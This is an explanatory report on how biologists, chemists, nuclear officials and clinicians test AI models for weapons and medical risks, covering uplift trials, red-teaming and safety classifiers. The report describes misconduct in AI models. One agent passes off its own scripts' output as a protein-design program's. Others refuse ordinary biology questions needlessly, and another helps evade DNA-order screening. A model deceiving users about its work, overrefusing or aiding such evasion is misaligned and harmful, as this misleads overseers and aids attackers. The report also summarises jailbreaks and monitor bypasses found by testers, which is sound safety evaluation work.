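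Torres says the field lacks good data on whether models make the most difference to people with laboratory experience or to "AI power users". None of these trials separates the effects of the two kinds of experience. OpenAI gave its experts and students different versions of GPT-4, Active Site trained all its novices alike, and Zhang and colleagues did not report scores by participants' experience with models.

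### Harmless stand-ins

Trials cannot ask people to make parts of a real biological weapon, because that would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In its trial, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and let people attempt tasks separately. Someone acting alone would also have to find a place to work, buy supplies without attracting attention and make each stage work with the next.

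These omissions make the trial easier than a real attempt, so its completion rates probably overstate what novices could do. The effect on the ratio between the groups is much less clear. The trial would have missed a benefit if models were especially good at helping people obtain materials or combine the stages, but models might help less than they did in the laboratory if those steps depended on money, patience or contacts.

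Torres thinks the results should temper concern about people without scientific training. Luca Righetti, another senior member of the team, warns against dismissing the fact that any novices produced a virus. Both views are reasonable. Five of the nine people who completed the core sequence worked without an AI model, so the novices' success is at least as much a reason to worry about what is already available on the internet as about AI.

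The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers whose models the participants used, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers say that funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main comparison before the trial began and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a model, which would have made it hard for anyone to steer the result.

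### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Active Site published it the following February. By then, according to Hindustan Times, developers had released four more frontier models with better biological abilities. Torres said the new models seemed less likely to produce plausible but wrong DNA sequences. Such errors were among the older models' main failings in the trial, so its results may understate what a novice could achieve now.

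New models became available while the trials were running. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, and 11 per cent of participants used it. Using the same models throughout would have made the results easier to interpret but more out of date when they were published.

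Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because novices need weeks to learn laboratory work, and careful blinding, analysis and security review take time. Hindustan Times suggests that developers might release models more slowly, or restrict a model that shows a large jump in biological ability until someone has measured the uplift. Trials could then influence a release, but this would place a heavy burden on the developer and on scientists who want the model for legitimate work. The alternative is to rely on quicker tests, which in this case suggested a far larger benefit than the laboratory trial found.

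The upper limit of 2.62 shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case even for mid-2025 models, since better tools or more skilled users might have got more out of those models. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in the year. If that trial keeps the same tasks and pass marks and recruits similar people, it could at least show how much difference newer models make.

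## Biologists who examined models before release in 2025 and 2026

A developer that plans to release a model next month can't wait for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so it asks biologists to use the model and report what they think. The biologists can answer within days and try things that no standard test includes, but it is hard to know how much to trust their answers.

OpenAI had six biologists use its o1 model for a week to answer long questions about biological risk. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searches, but only two said it significantly helped them find information they would not have found online. Speed matters less if the user would have found the information anyway, though an easily discouraged user might have given up.

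### Seven specialists and ChatGPT agent

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long, multi-step tasks. The experts tried potentially dangerous tasks, then filled in a survey on how well the model had done, how much it would help people at various skill levels, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew.

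The experts rated the model's success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. When they wanted information, such as a laboratory procedure or advice on a failed experiment, the model did about as well as a specialist. It did worse when it had to operate software or complete a series of actions, perhaps because of incomplete replies and technical glitches.

The score of 7.7 is weak evidence because it came from only seven people, on tasks they chose themselves. OpenAI did not publish how much the experts disagreed, or any figures for how much they thought the model would help a novice. Their comments are more informative. They expected the largest gains among graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement and might do days of research in minutes. They thought less experienced people would still lack practical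 skill, and that some of the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. They worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

These are guesses about other people, and the specialists surveyed for the laboratory trial had guessed badly. OpenAI also tested novices, who were contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two long quizzes about known biological threats, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only ordinary resources such as search engines. On one quiz, people with the model averaged 50.5 per cent and people without it 44.7 per cent. On the other, they averaged 36.9 and 37.8 per cent. The test could detect only a large effect, and the novices used the version with safeguards, so the results can't confirm or refute what the experts thought a helpful-only model could do.

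OpenAI also hired specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national-security work in the life sciences, to see whether the model could help design a new biological threat. They found that it was good at bringing together published research but did not significantly help them design anything new, feasible and dangerous. None of their conversations reached OpenAI's "Critical" risk level.

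The seven experts' effect on the release is unclear. OpenAI later described their work as part of its overall assessment, but it explained its decision to apply precautions for High biological capability by citing a small improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold. Outside specialists had a clearer influence on the safeguards. OpenAI's threshold concerns help to novices, but specialists who advised the company on how people might misuse the model identified help to existing experts as a further danger. OpenAI added protections against that before the launch.

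Less is documented about GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. OpenAI wrote that the system cards for both launches covered the expert panel, but the GPT-5 card does not list a panel among its biological evaluations, so there is no size or score to compare with the earlier one. OpenAI again applied its precautions for High capability, this time mainly to prepare for later versions.

Anthropic has drawn a stronger conclusion about its own Fable 5 model. In August 2026, in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, it said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. The quoted passage does not include the number of experts Anthropic compared it with or their scores. The conclusion did affect the product, which passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial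 intelligence*. The first filters blocked many ordinary biology questions, but Anthropic said an August update cut those false alarms by about 85 per cent.

### Testing without refusals

Biologists don't need to know any jailbreaks to test a helpful-only model, a version without the safeguards that make it refuse requests. This mattered greatly when SecureBio tested GPT-5 before its release on long written tasks and tasks that required software. The version with safeguards refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version outperformed experienced people on some of the tasks. When SecureBio assessed another unreleased model, frequent refusals limited what it could conclude from a protein-design test.

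Testing a helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed, does not test the product's safeguards. A dangerous answer from such a model does not show that a criminal could get the same answer from the product, and the biologists who obtained it may not know how difficult that would be.

The training that removes refusals from the helpful-only version may also make it slightly less capable. According to OpenAI, the ordinary version of GPT-5 scored 53.7 per cent on SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, and the helpful-only version scored 42.9 per cent. For the older o3 model, the scores were 58.3 and 46.0 per cent. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very specialised knowledge, the helpful-only versions did about as well as the ordinary ones. The two versions of GPT-5 were also dated almost two weeks apart and may have differed in other ways. If the helpful-only version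 is less capable, experts who test it could underrate the model that the public will use.

SecureBio's testing of ChatGPT agent shows how easily a tester could mistake a technical fault for a lack of knowledge. Partway through, the model stopped searching and working in long chains of steps, and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's on the same questions. The testers recognised the change because they knew how the agent normally worked and had o3's results for comparison. A biologist with three hours and no earlier results might have concluded that the model was weak in that area.

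In another of SecureBio's tests, the agent could not install a program for designing proteins. It wrote its own scripts instead and presented their output as the program's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same thing. A protein expert unfamiliar with AI models might evaluate the sequences carefully without checking how they were produced.

### What David Relman saw

The best-known account of this work comes from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the American government on biological threats. He described it to the New York Times for the April 2026 article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. La Nación covered the story in Spanish in *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*.

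An AI company hired Relman to test a chatbot before its release. At home one evening in the summer of 2025, he read its explanation of how to alter a notorious pathogen to resist known treatments. The chatbot then described how to release the pathogen by exploiting a security weakness in a large public transport system, with a plan for causing many casualties and avoiding capture. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, in the English version quoted by Futurism.

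Relman did not name the pathogen, for fear of inspiring someone, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. He said the company added some safeguards after his test but that he thought them insufficient.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the Times transcripts of conversations with AI chatbots. In one, ChatGPT described a method of spreading biological material over a city. In another, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock farming, and in a third, Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. According to SFist, Esvelt has spent years testing AI systems and documenting the results, so the transcripts may reflect that practice as well as his knowledge of genetics.

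The companies disputed that these conversations amounted to a dangerous capability. Alex Sanderford, who is responsible for safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, told the Times there was "an enormous difference" between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need to act. OpenAI said this kind of expert testing did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also said the answers reflected public information. Relman has not named the company that hired him, so readers can't tell whether any of these replies concerned the model he tested.

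Relman said the model suggested things he had not considered, and Sanderford said a suggestion may not work. Both sides could be right, because an answer can alarm a well-informed scientist and still contain an error that would ruin an attempt to follow it. LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα* describes one such answer, a long account of how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The account was not entirely accurate, but experts thought it could help someone who already knew the field.

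Nobody can decide between them by having someone follow the instructions. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times in a report carried by The Irish Times that "you can't test biology end to end". Only partial tests remain. Several specialists could compare Relman's transcript with plans written without a model, without knowing which was which, and look for mistakes that would make each one fail. Another group could spend a day trying to find the same material with a search engine. For the laboratory steps, novices could attempt harmless equivalents with and without the model, as they did in Active Site's trial.

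The specialists would need to include more than microbiologists, because half of what frightened Relman concerned a transport system, the number of casualties and the chance of arrest. A microbiologist can say whether a change to a pathogen makes sense, but someone who protects railways for a living would be a better judge of the supposed weakness in the transport system, and might have known about it for years. The model may have impressed Relman with ideas that are commonplace in another profession. Even so, it had supplied knowledge that a would-be attacker with a biology degree would also lack.

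OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4's main risk lay in gathering obscure public information for non-experts, which weakens the argument about public information. The company added safeguards after Relman's test, so it seems to have taken at least some of the conversation seriously, although it may only have been cautious. Relman told the Financial Times that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

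OpenAI has since tried to examine a model's dangerous ideas more directly. According to its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Turner quotes, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards in a secure setting. They looked for sensitive information about existing and new threats, using short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacked specialised knowledge and was just starting to look for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new.

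That seems very different from Relman's experience, but the two experts wanted new threats, while Relman's chatbot had modified a well-known one and planned its release. Short prompts suit the attacker OpenAI had in mind. But they are also close to the least anyone could do to draw out a model's abilities, so the result is little evidence of what a persistent user with some knowledge of biology would get. OpenAI reasonably withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous, but this means readers cannot examine the two experts' verdict.

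### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio combines biologists' opinions with tests that it repeats on one model after another. Its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, in the autumn of 2026, is a good example of the two together and of how quickly such work has to happen. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
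| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model. Some had all the safeguards of the finished product. One kept the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model but ran without the separate biological filters. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither trained refusals nor filters, so it amounts to a helpful-only model.

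One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models with their filters off had refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1 per cent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio considered only partial protection because the same help might apply to a harmful sequence. After SecureBio's preliminary report, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

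The versions with full safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the product about to be released to the public still blocked it, but a second layer of protection had been lost. SecureBio argues that this layer matters because someone might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI may switch them off for approved users.

SecureBio could not have found the fault in the finished product, whose filters hid it, or in the version without guardrails, which was supposed to answer everything. A biologist who received only one of these, as most of the experts in OpenAI's panels did, could have worked for weeks without finding it. SecureBio needed the version in between and a record of how earlier models had behaved on the same test. The test also required people who understood why DNA suppliers check their orders and what would count as helping someone evade those checks.

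The other results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on the test about dangerous pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. These scores exclude the questions it refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help a member of the public would get.

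Eight members of SecureBio's AI group examined ChatGPT agent, including two virologists with six and ten years of practical work on dangerous human viruses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio used employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics (the use of computing to analyse biological data). Virologists also questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand. SecureBio's other tests require someone who can connect models to software, run them repeatedly and distinguish a refusal from a failure. Unlike a panel of seven visiting biologists, SecureBio has staff for both kinds of work, though its summaries do not give the number of individuals who can do both.

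In conversations that supplemented the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that a person still had to direct it because its judgement and perspective were limited. A benchmark with fixed answers would have missed this. After OpenAI released the model to a limited group, SecureBio tested its refusals with a mix of harmless and dangerous questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 per cent of the harmless ones properly but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

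OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio kept control of its own methods. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* forbids funding that depends on the results. The non-profit asks developers to cover its costs for some projects and takes no money for others, and it discloses which. It also promises to say publicly when it thinks it had too little access to judge a model. These rules cannot lengthen the time available for an assessment, however. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after it first saw GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model was released four days after its final report. A fault that OpenAI could not fix by retraining quickly would have been much harder to deal with on that schedule.

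### Biologists and safeguard specialists on the same model

OpenAI has also had biologists test its safeguards, alongside specialists in bypassing them. Both groups tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so these tests provide the most direct comparisons available between the two groups. The specialists came from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety; Gray Swan, a security company that runs an online platform where people compete to break models; and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

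| Model | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Not published | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours | Three weaknesses, each in only some of the defences |
| ChatGPT agent | AISI | Four rounds | Seven attacks that worked across many requests |
| GPT-5 | 19 people with PhDs in biology | About 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, three with practically useful content |
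| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the monitoring that badly damaged the answers |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan's participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports of success, which OpenAI sorted into six groups |
| GPT-5 | AISI | Not published | Several ways past the model's refusals, one of which passed every layer |

The specialists seem to have been better than the biologists at finding general weaknesses. A method that works across many requests threatens the whole system, while a biologist who gets a bad answer from a model may have found only that one. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three useful answers that the biologists got from GPT-5, but AISI found a method that got past the monitor too.

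But AISI had much more information than the biologists. OpenAI gave it access to the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content and the monitoring models' written reasoning, none of which ordinary users can see. OpenAI says this access made weaknesses easier to find. The biologists might have done better with the same help, if they had known how to use it. The counts also measure different things, since one of AISI's attacks might account for hundreds of individual bad answers.

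The biologists could tell which of those answers mattered. Most of their 46 reports on GPT-5 contained some forbidden material, but OpenAI judged that only three were specific enough to be of practical use. A jailbreak specialist may mistake a long, technical reply for a successful one. Of 60 sampled examples from Gray Swan's participants, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were harmless answers that OpenAI's marking scheme had wrongly counted as dangerous.

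Biologists also submitted 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent had been unnecessarily cautious about safe biology. Recognizing that a refused question was harmless takes some knowledge of biology, and people whose task is to break the safeguards have little reason to look for such cases.

OpenAI later used some of the biologists' harder prompts as a test. ChatGPT agent, relying on its training alone, gave unsafe replies to 12 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent of a sample that resembled risky requests from ordinary users. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 8 per cent of the biologists' prompts and 4 per cent of the sample. The biologists' prompts were harder to handle safely, but the difference is exaggerated because OpenAI had chosen challenging ones.

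About half of the 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 had substantial experience testing OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI chose the rest for their knowledge of computational biology. Comparing the two halves could have shown how much familiarity with models helps a biologist, but OpenAI published only the combined results. Separate results would still have needed careful interpretation, because the 19 shared their discoveries in a chat channel and built on one another's work. The 16 biologists who tested ChatGPT agent had all taken part in earlier biosafety exercises, so neither team represents biologists who are new to this kind of testing.

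OpenAI also used the ChatGPT agent exercise to check its human reviewers. For two days it sent the testers' traffic through its ordinary enforcement process, and the reviewers banned every tester who was active in that time. Few attackers would be as conspicuous as the testers, but the result suggests that someone who gets one answer out of a model may lose the account before getting another.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

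Most of these arrangements last a few weeks and end when the model is released. In autumn 2026 the British government announced a more permanent institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind in the world. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

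The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to give the lab trusted access to its Gemini and specialised scientific models. The lab is part of a wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which the newspaper reports at £165 million.

A lasting institution with its own scientists could run experiments that a panel cannot, and could keep biologists in contact with models for years rather than hours. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told the Financial Times that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments", and few outside assessors can afford many of those. Hindustan Times does not say whether the lab will test models before release, or whether it could publish a finding that a company disliked.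 Its freedom to publish matters because up to two-thirds of its money would come from two of the companies whose models it might have to judge.

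## Chemists, nuclear specialists and clinicians as judges of a model's answers

Anthropic, at least, has given chemistry less attention than biology. Its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biological risk, and neither its staff nor outsiders evaluated the model for chemical risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer that tests a model on chemistry needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones, and being a chemist doesn't always qualify someone to do this.

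### How chemists wrote and sat ChemBench

Chemists at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, in Germany, built ChemBench to measure how much chemistry language models know. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports that it contains 2,788 questions with answers, which test knowledge, reasoning, calculation and intuition. The group's leader recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that he expected the project to take weeks, but it took months. Everyone in his new research group collected and reviewed questions daily. Some difficulties had little to do with chemistry, such as getting the software that read the models' answers to handle scientific notation and Roman numerals.

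The group then asked colleagues to take the test, because nobody knew whether 20 or 80 per cent would be a good score. The questions described molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Most chemists do not find SMILES intuitive, so the group built a website that drew the molecules. Without the drawings, the test would partly have measured how well chemists read SMILES, and the human baseline would have been too low.

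In *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, a report from the university, Körner calls the nineteen participants experienced experts, but the group's leader says they included chemistry PhD students. A model that outscores doctoral students may not outscore senior specialists. The chemists could use Google or chemistry software for part of the test, while the models had only what they learned in training. The group also tested two AI agents with access to tools, but both did worse than the best models.

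*A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 64 per cent, the highest of any model in the published comparison. Accounts differ on how thoroughly the models beat the humans. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, which covered an early version of the study, said the models did better in every topic. The group's leader later wrote only that the leading models did better on significant portions of the test.

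The chemists sometimes admitted that they could not answer with certainty. The best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, especially when they had to interpret chemical structures, for instance to predict an NMR spectrum (a measurement chemists use to work out a molecule's structure). Noticing such errors takes knowledge of the subject, as it did in the GPT-4 exercise.

A total score also hides large differences between topics. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* tested its own system on ChemBench and reported scores of 93 per cent in general chemistry and 59 per cent in analytical chemistry. A good total also doesn't mean that a model can help in a laboratory. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) used private experimental data to test whether models could predict the outcome of a reaction or choose a catalyst. They struggled with both, though they did reasonably well on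 basic questions about small molecules. The test gave them no chance to try an idea and learn from the result, as a chemist would.

TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development* uses ChemBench to measure how close models are to helping someone make chemical weapons. The top score is 66 per cent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the page lists as 13 months old. Questions based on university curricula seem a poor guide to weapons work, whatever the score.

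### How far to trust a single chemist

In *ChemExplain* (2026), a newer benchmark, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how often one chemist is wrong. One of them scored 94.1 per cent on questions from his own field. A chemist can therefore be an excellent judge of answers in their own field but a mediocre judge of answers outside it.

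They mostly made different mistakes. Two or three of the eight were wrong on 414 of the questions, and on 321 of those they chose different wrong answers. At least five of the eight picked the official answer on 94 per cent of the questions, so a majority vote would have been far more reliable than a typical member.

The same vote would have exposed most of the errors made by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. At least five chemists knew the right answer to 125 of the 140 questions it got wrong. The other 15 were among the 36 questions on which the chemists had no such majority. The model did worse on those 36, where the panel was least able to correct it, getting about 42 per cent wrong, compared with 22 per cent of the rest.

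These were multiple-choice questions. A long answer about a weapon is harder to judge, and there may be no official answer to compare it with.

### Who judges answers about chemical weapons

Anthropic has since consulted experts on chemical weapons, but apparently very few. Three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons, according to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the company's findings on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic bases its conclusion about the overall risk mainly on weaknesses that expert and non-expert red-teamers found in the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. The reviewers also object that Anthropic did not ask any third party to check the conclusion.

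Finding no danger is weak evidence of safety, especially when the group is this small. If none of the three works on a particular class of compounds, they may be unable to tell a good answer about it from a bad one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more experts could examine such judgements if companies published more about their tests. It notes that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before a release, which makes outside scrutiny afterwards more useful.

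Gray Swan, the security company whose users tried to break GPT-5's safeguards, tests how well models resist requests for help with chemical weapons. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the result is the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. In November 2026 it was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These are low figures for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of at least one success:

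1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, since a person may learn from failures or keep repeating a method that never works.

The tracker's overview credits the benchmarks to machine-learning researchers and does not mention chemists or explain who checks the chemistry in a successful jailbreak. Most successful jailbreaks may yield nothing of practical use, as with the biologists' reports on GPT-5. If Gray Swan counts every such reply, its figures measure how often safeguards fail but overstate how often an attacker gets real help. A judge without chemistry training could also miss a short, correct hint among general remarks, which would make the figures too low. The company keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outside chemists from checking them.

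Specialists may not be needed to judge plain refusals, because a model can probably recognise a refusal well enough. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote thousands of queries about serious crimes and used another model to judge whether Grok 4 had correctly refused them. Judging whether a page of reaction conditions would work is a different sort of task and may require a chemist.

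osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a specialist newsletter, makes a broader complaint. Chemical benchmarks measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, needs to know whether AI can help it detect a weapons programme in public information. To write that test, developers would need people who have investigated such programmes, and a synthetic chemist would not do.

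### A nuclear filter built around secrets

Anthropic could recruit more chemists, but assessing answers about nuclear weapons was harder because the people best able to recognise a dangerous answer hold classified knowledge that they may not share with the company. These experts work for or with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

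According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then compiled a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two groups.

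Testing the classifier was the next difficulty, because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

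The officials and Anthropic's engineers needed only to agree on which conversations belonged in which group. The officials did not have to explain why a particular sign worried them or know how to build a classifier, and the engineers did not have to know how to build a bomb.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. Since all its errors were missed weapons prompts, these figures also reveal roughly what the test contained. If *h* is the share of prompts about weapons, then:

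(1 − 0.948) × h = 1 − 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

With about 300 prompts, that leaves only around 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have had almost a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate matters. At a rate of 1 per cent, 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 1,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attempts to get help with a weapon.

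The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Anthropic corrected this with a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together, which supplied the missing context. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, and a careful attacker would try to sound innocent.

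At the time of the announcement, the classifier was an experimental addition to Anthropic's safeguards and monitored part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA.

The secrecy that made this arrangement necessary also limits what anyone can conclude from it. Anthropic cannot know what NNSA left off the list, and everyone else has to trust both organisations. If some of the most revealing signs are classified, the classifier may miss conversations that contain them, and only NNSA could notice. NNSA could look for these gaps by running the classifier in its own secure environment on prompts it cannot share, but Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

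### Clinicians and engineers at the same table

Medical red-teaming usually concerns well-meaning users, so clinicians need to know what a colleague would plausibly ask a model and which mistakes would hurt a patient, but they do not have to think like attackers.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at Stanford University where 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals tried to make ChatGPT fail at medical work. Every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The organisers explained red teaming, gave example tasks and supplied invented patient notes. Participants had to write difficult but realistic prompts, and could not simply tell the model to behave like a racist doctor.

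The participants' 376 prompts went to three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later to GPT-4o, which produced 1,504 responses in total. The teams graded responses themselves, and six medical students with access to a medical library then reviewed all of them. Two students judged each response and a third settled disagreements. The students found 303 responses, or 20.1 per cent, inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. About half of these contained invented or incorrect information. The share of inappropriate responses ranged from 16.5 per cent for GPT-4 to 25.8 per cent for GPT-3.5.

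Participants wrote these prompts to expose weaknesses, so a doctor who uses ChatGPT should not expect one bad answer in five. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a later review of the research, gives 20.1 per cent as the share of inappropriate responses in medical contexts without this qualification.

Newer versions did worse on some prompts. GPT-3.5 properly answered 81 prompts that at least one GPT-4 version got wrong, and only 12 prompts drew wrong answers from every version. Some of this may be chance variation between runs. Even so, a clinician who has learned one version's faults may miss different faults in the next.

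Chang and colleagues noticed that clinicians tended to contribute medical scenarios, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants suggested ways of wording prompts. One of the exercise's more useful findings, which drew on both, was that the model was more likely to go wrong when a prompt assumed the answer to a question instead of asking it. The model answered no when asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place. But when asked to draft a letter about a patient's brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, GPT-4 wrote it.

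The researchers conclude that healthcare professionals without a technical background can help to test models. That may well be true, but the Stanford clinicians worked with a computer scientist, so their results provide little evidence of what they would have found alone.

### Would developers have missed the faults?

In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) discuss a workshop at a medical machine-learning conference in August 2024. They write that clinicians can help identify faults that developers without clinical expertise may not recognise.

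The workshop had 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, in 12 groups that each included at least one clinical expert. The organisers assumed no experience with language models. In a short warm-up, they explained that the models were not all-knowing and had participants ask about the leading causes of death in the United States and upload a picture. The groups then had about two hours. In each group, a clinician described their work, and the group thought of questions a model might help with and reported any answers that could cause harm.

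They reported 32 prompts that produced such answers. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these a team of engineers would have found. The published examples suggest that engineers would have found some but not others.

In one exercise, a participant described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and a separate pain shooting down the back of her leg. The prompt gave GPT-4o the role of a joint-replacement surgeon, and the model recommended a knee replacement. The organisers explain that she probably had sciatica, another nerve problem or an inflamed bursa, none of which is a good reason for that operation. An engineer could easily have accepted the recommendation. At Stanford, one model ruled out a type of heart attack because its usual sign was missing from an electrocardiogram, and it took a reviewer with medical training to point out that the sign may appear hours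 later.

People without clinical training could have spotted other faults. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become. A Stanford participant asked for the due date of a patient whose last period had begun on 1 September, and GPT-3.5 gave 30 November, only three months later, although pregnancy lasts about nine.

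But an engineer might never have thought to ask about spinal surgery. Clinicians seem to have contributed at least as much by knowing what to ask as by judging the replies, but the workshop's claim covers only the judging. To measure either contribution, organisers could give clinicians, engineers and mixed groups the same models for two hours, then have doctors judge the results without knowing which group had found what. Some groups would also have to judge answers to questions that other people had written, to separate the asking from the judging.

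Two to four months after the workshop, the organisers tried the prompts again, a useful check that many red-teaming exercises omit. The same fault appeared in 27 of the 37 cases where they could repeat a prompt on the model that had first failed. They could also test GPT-4o for 14 faults that participants had first found in other models, and it showed only 4 of them. Because the organisers had recorded only failures, they could not estimate how often any of the models gave a harmful answer.

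Some more recent work automates part of the questioning. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a system that automatically alters prompts to make medical models fail, while physicians help design the checks and judge the medically important failures. This allows far more attempts than a two-hour workshop, but may leave less room for questions from a clinician's daily work.

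## Cybersecurity specialists in model testing

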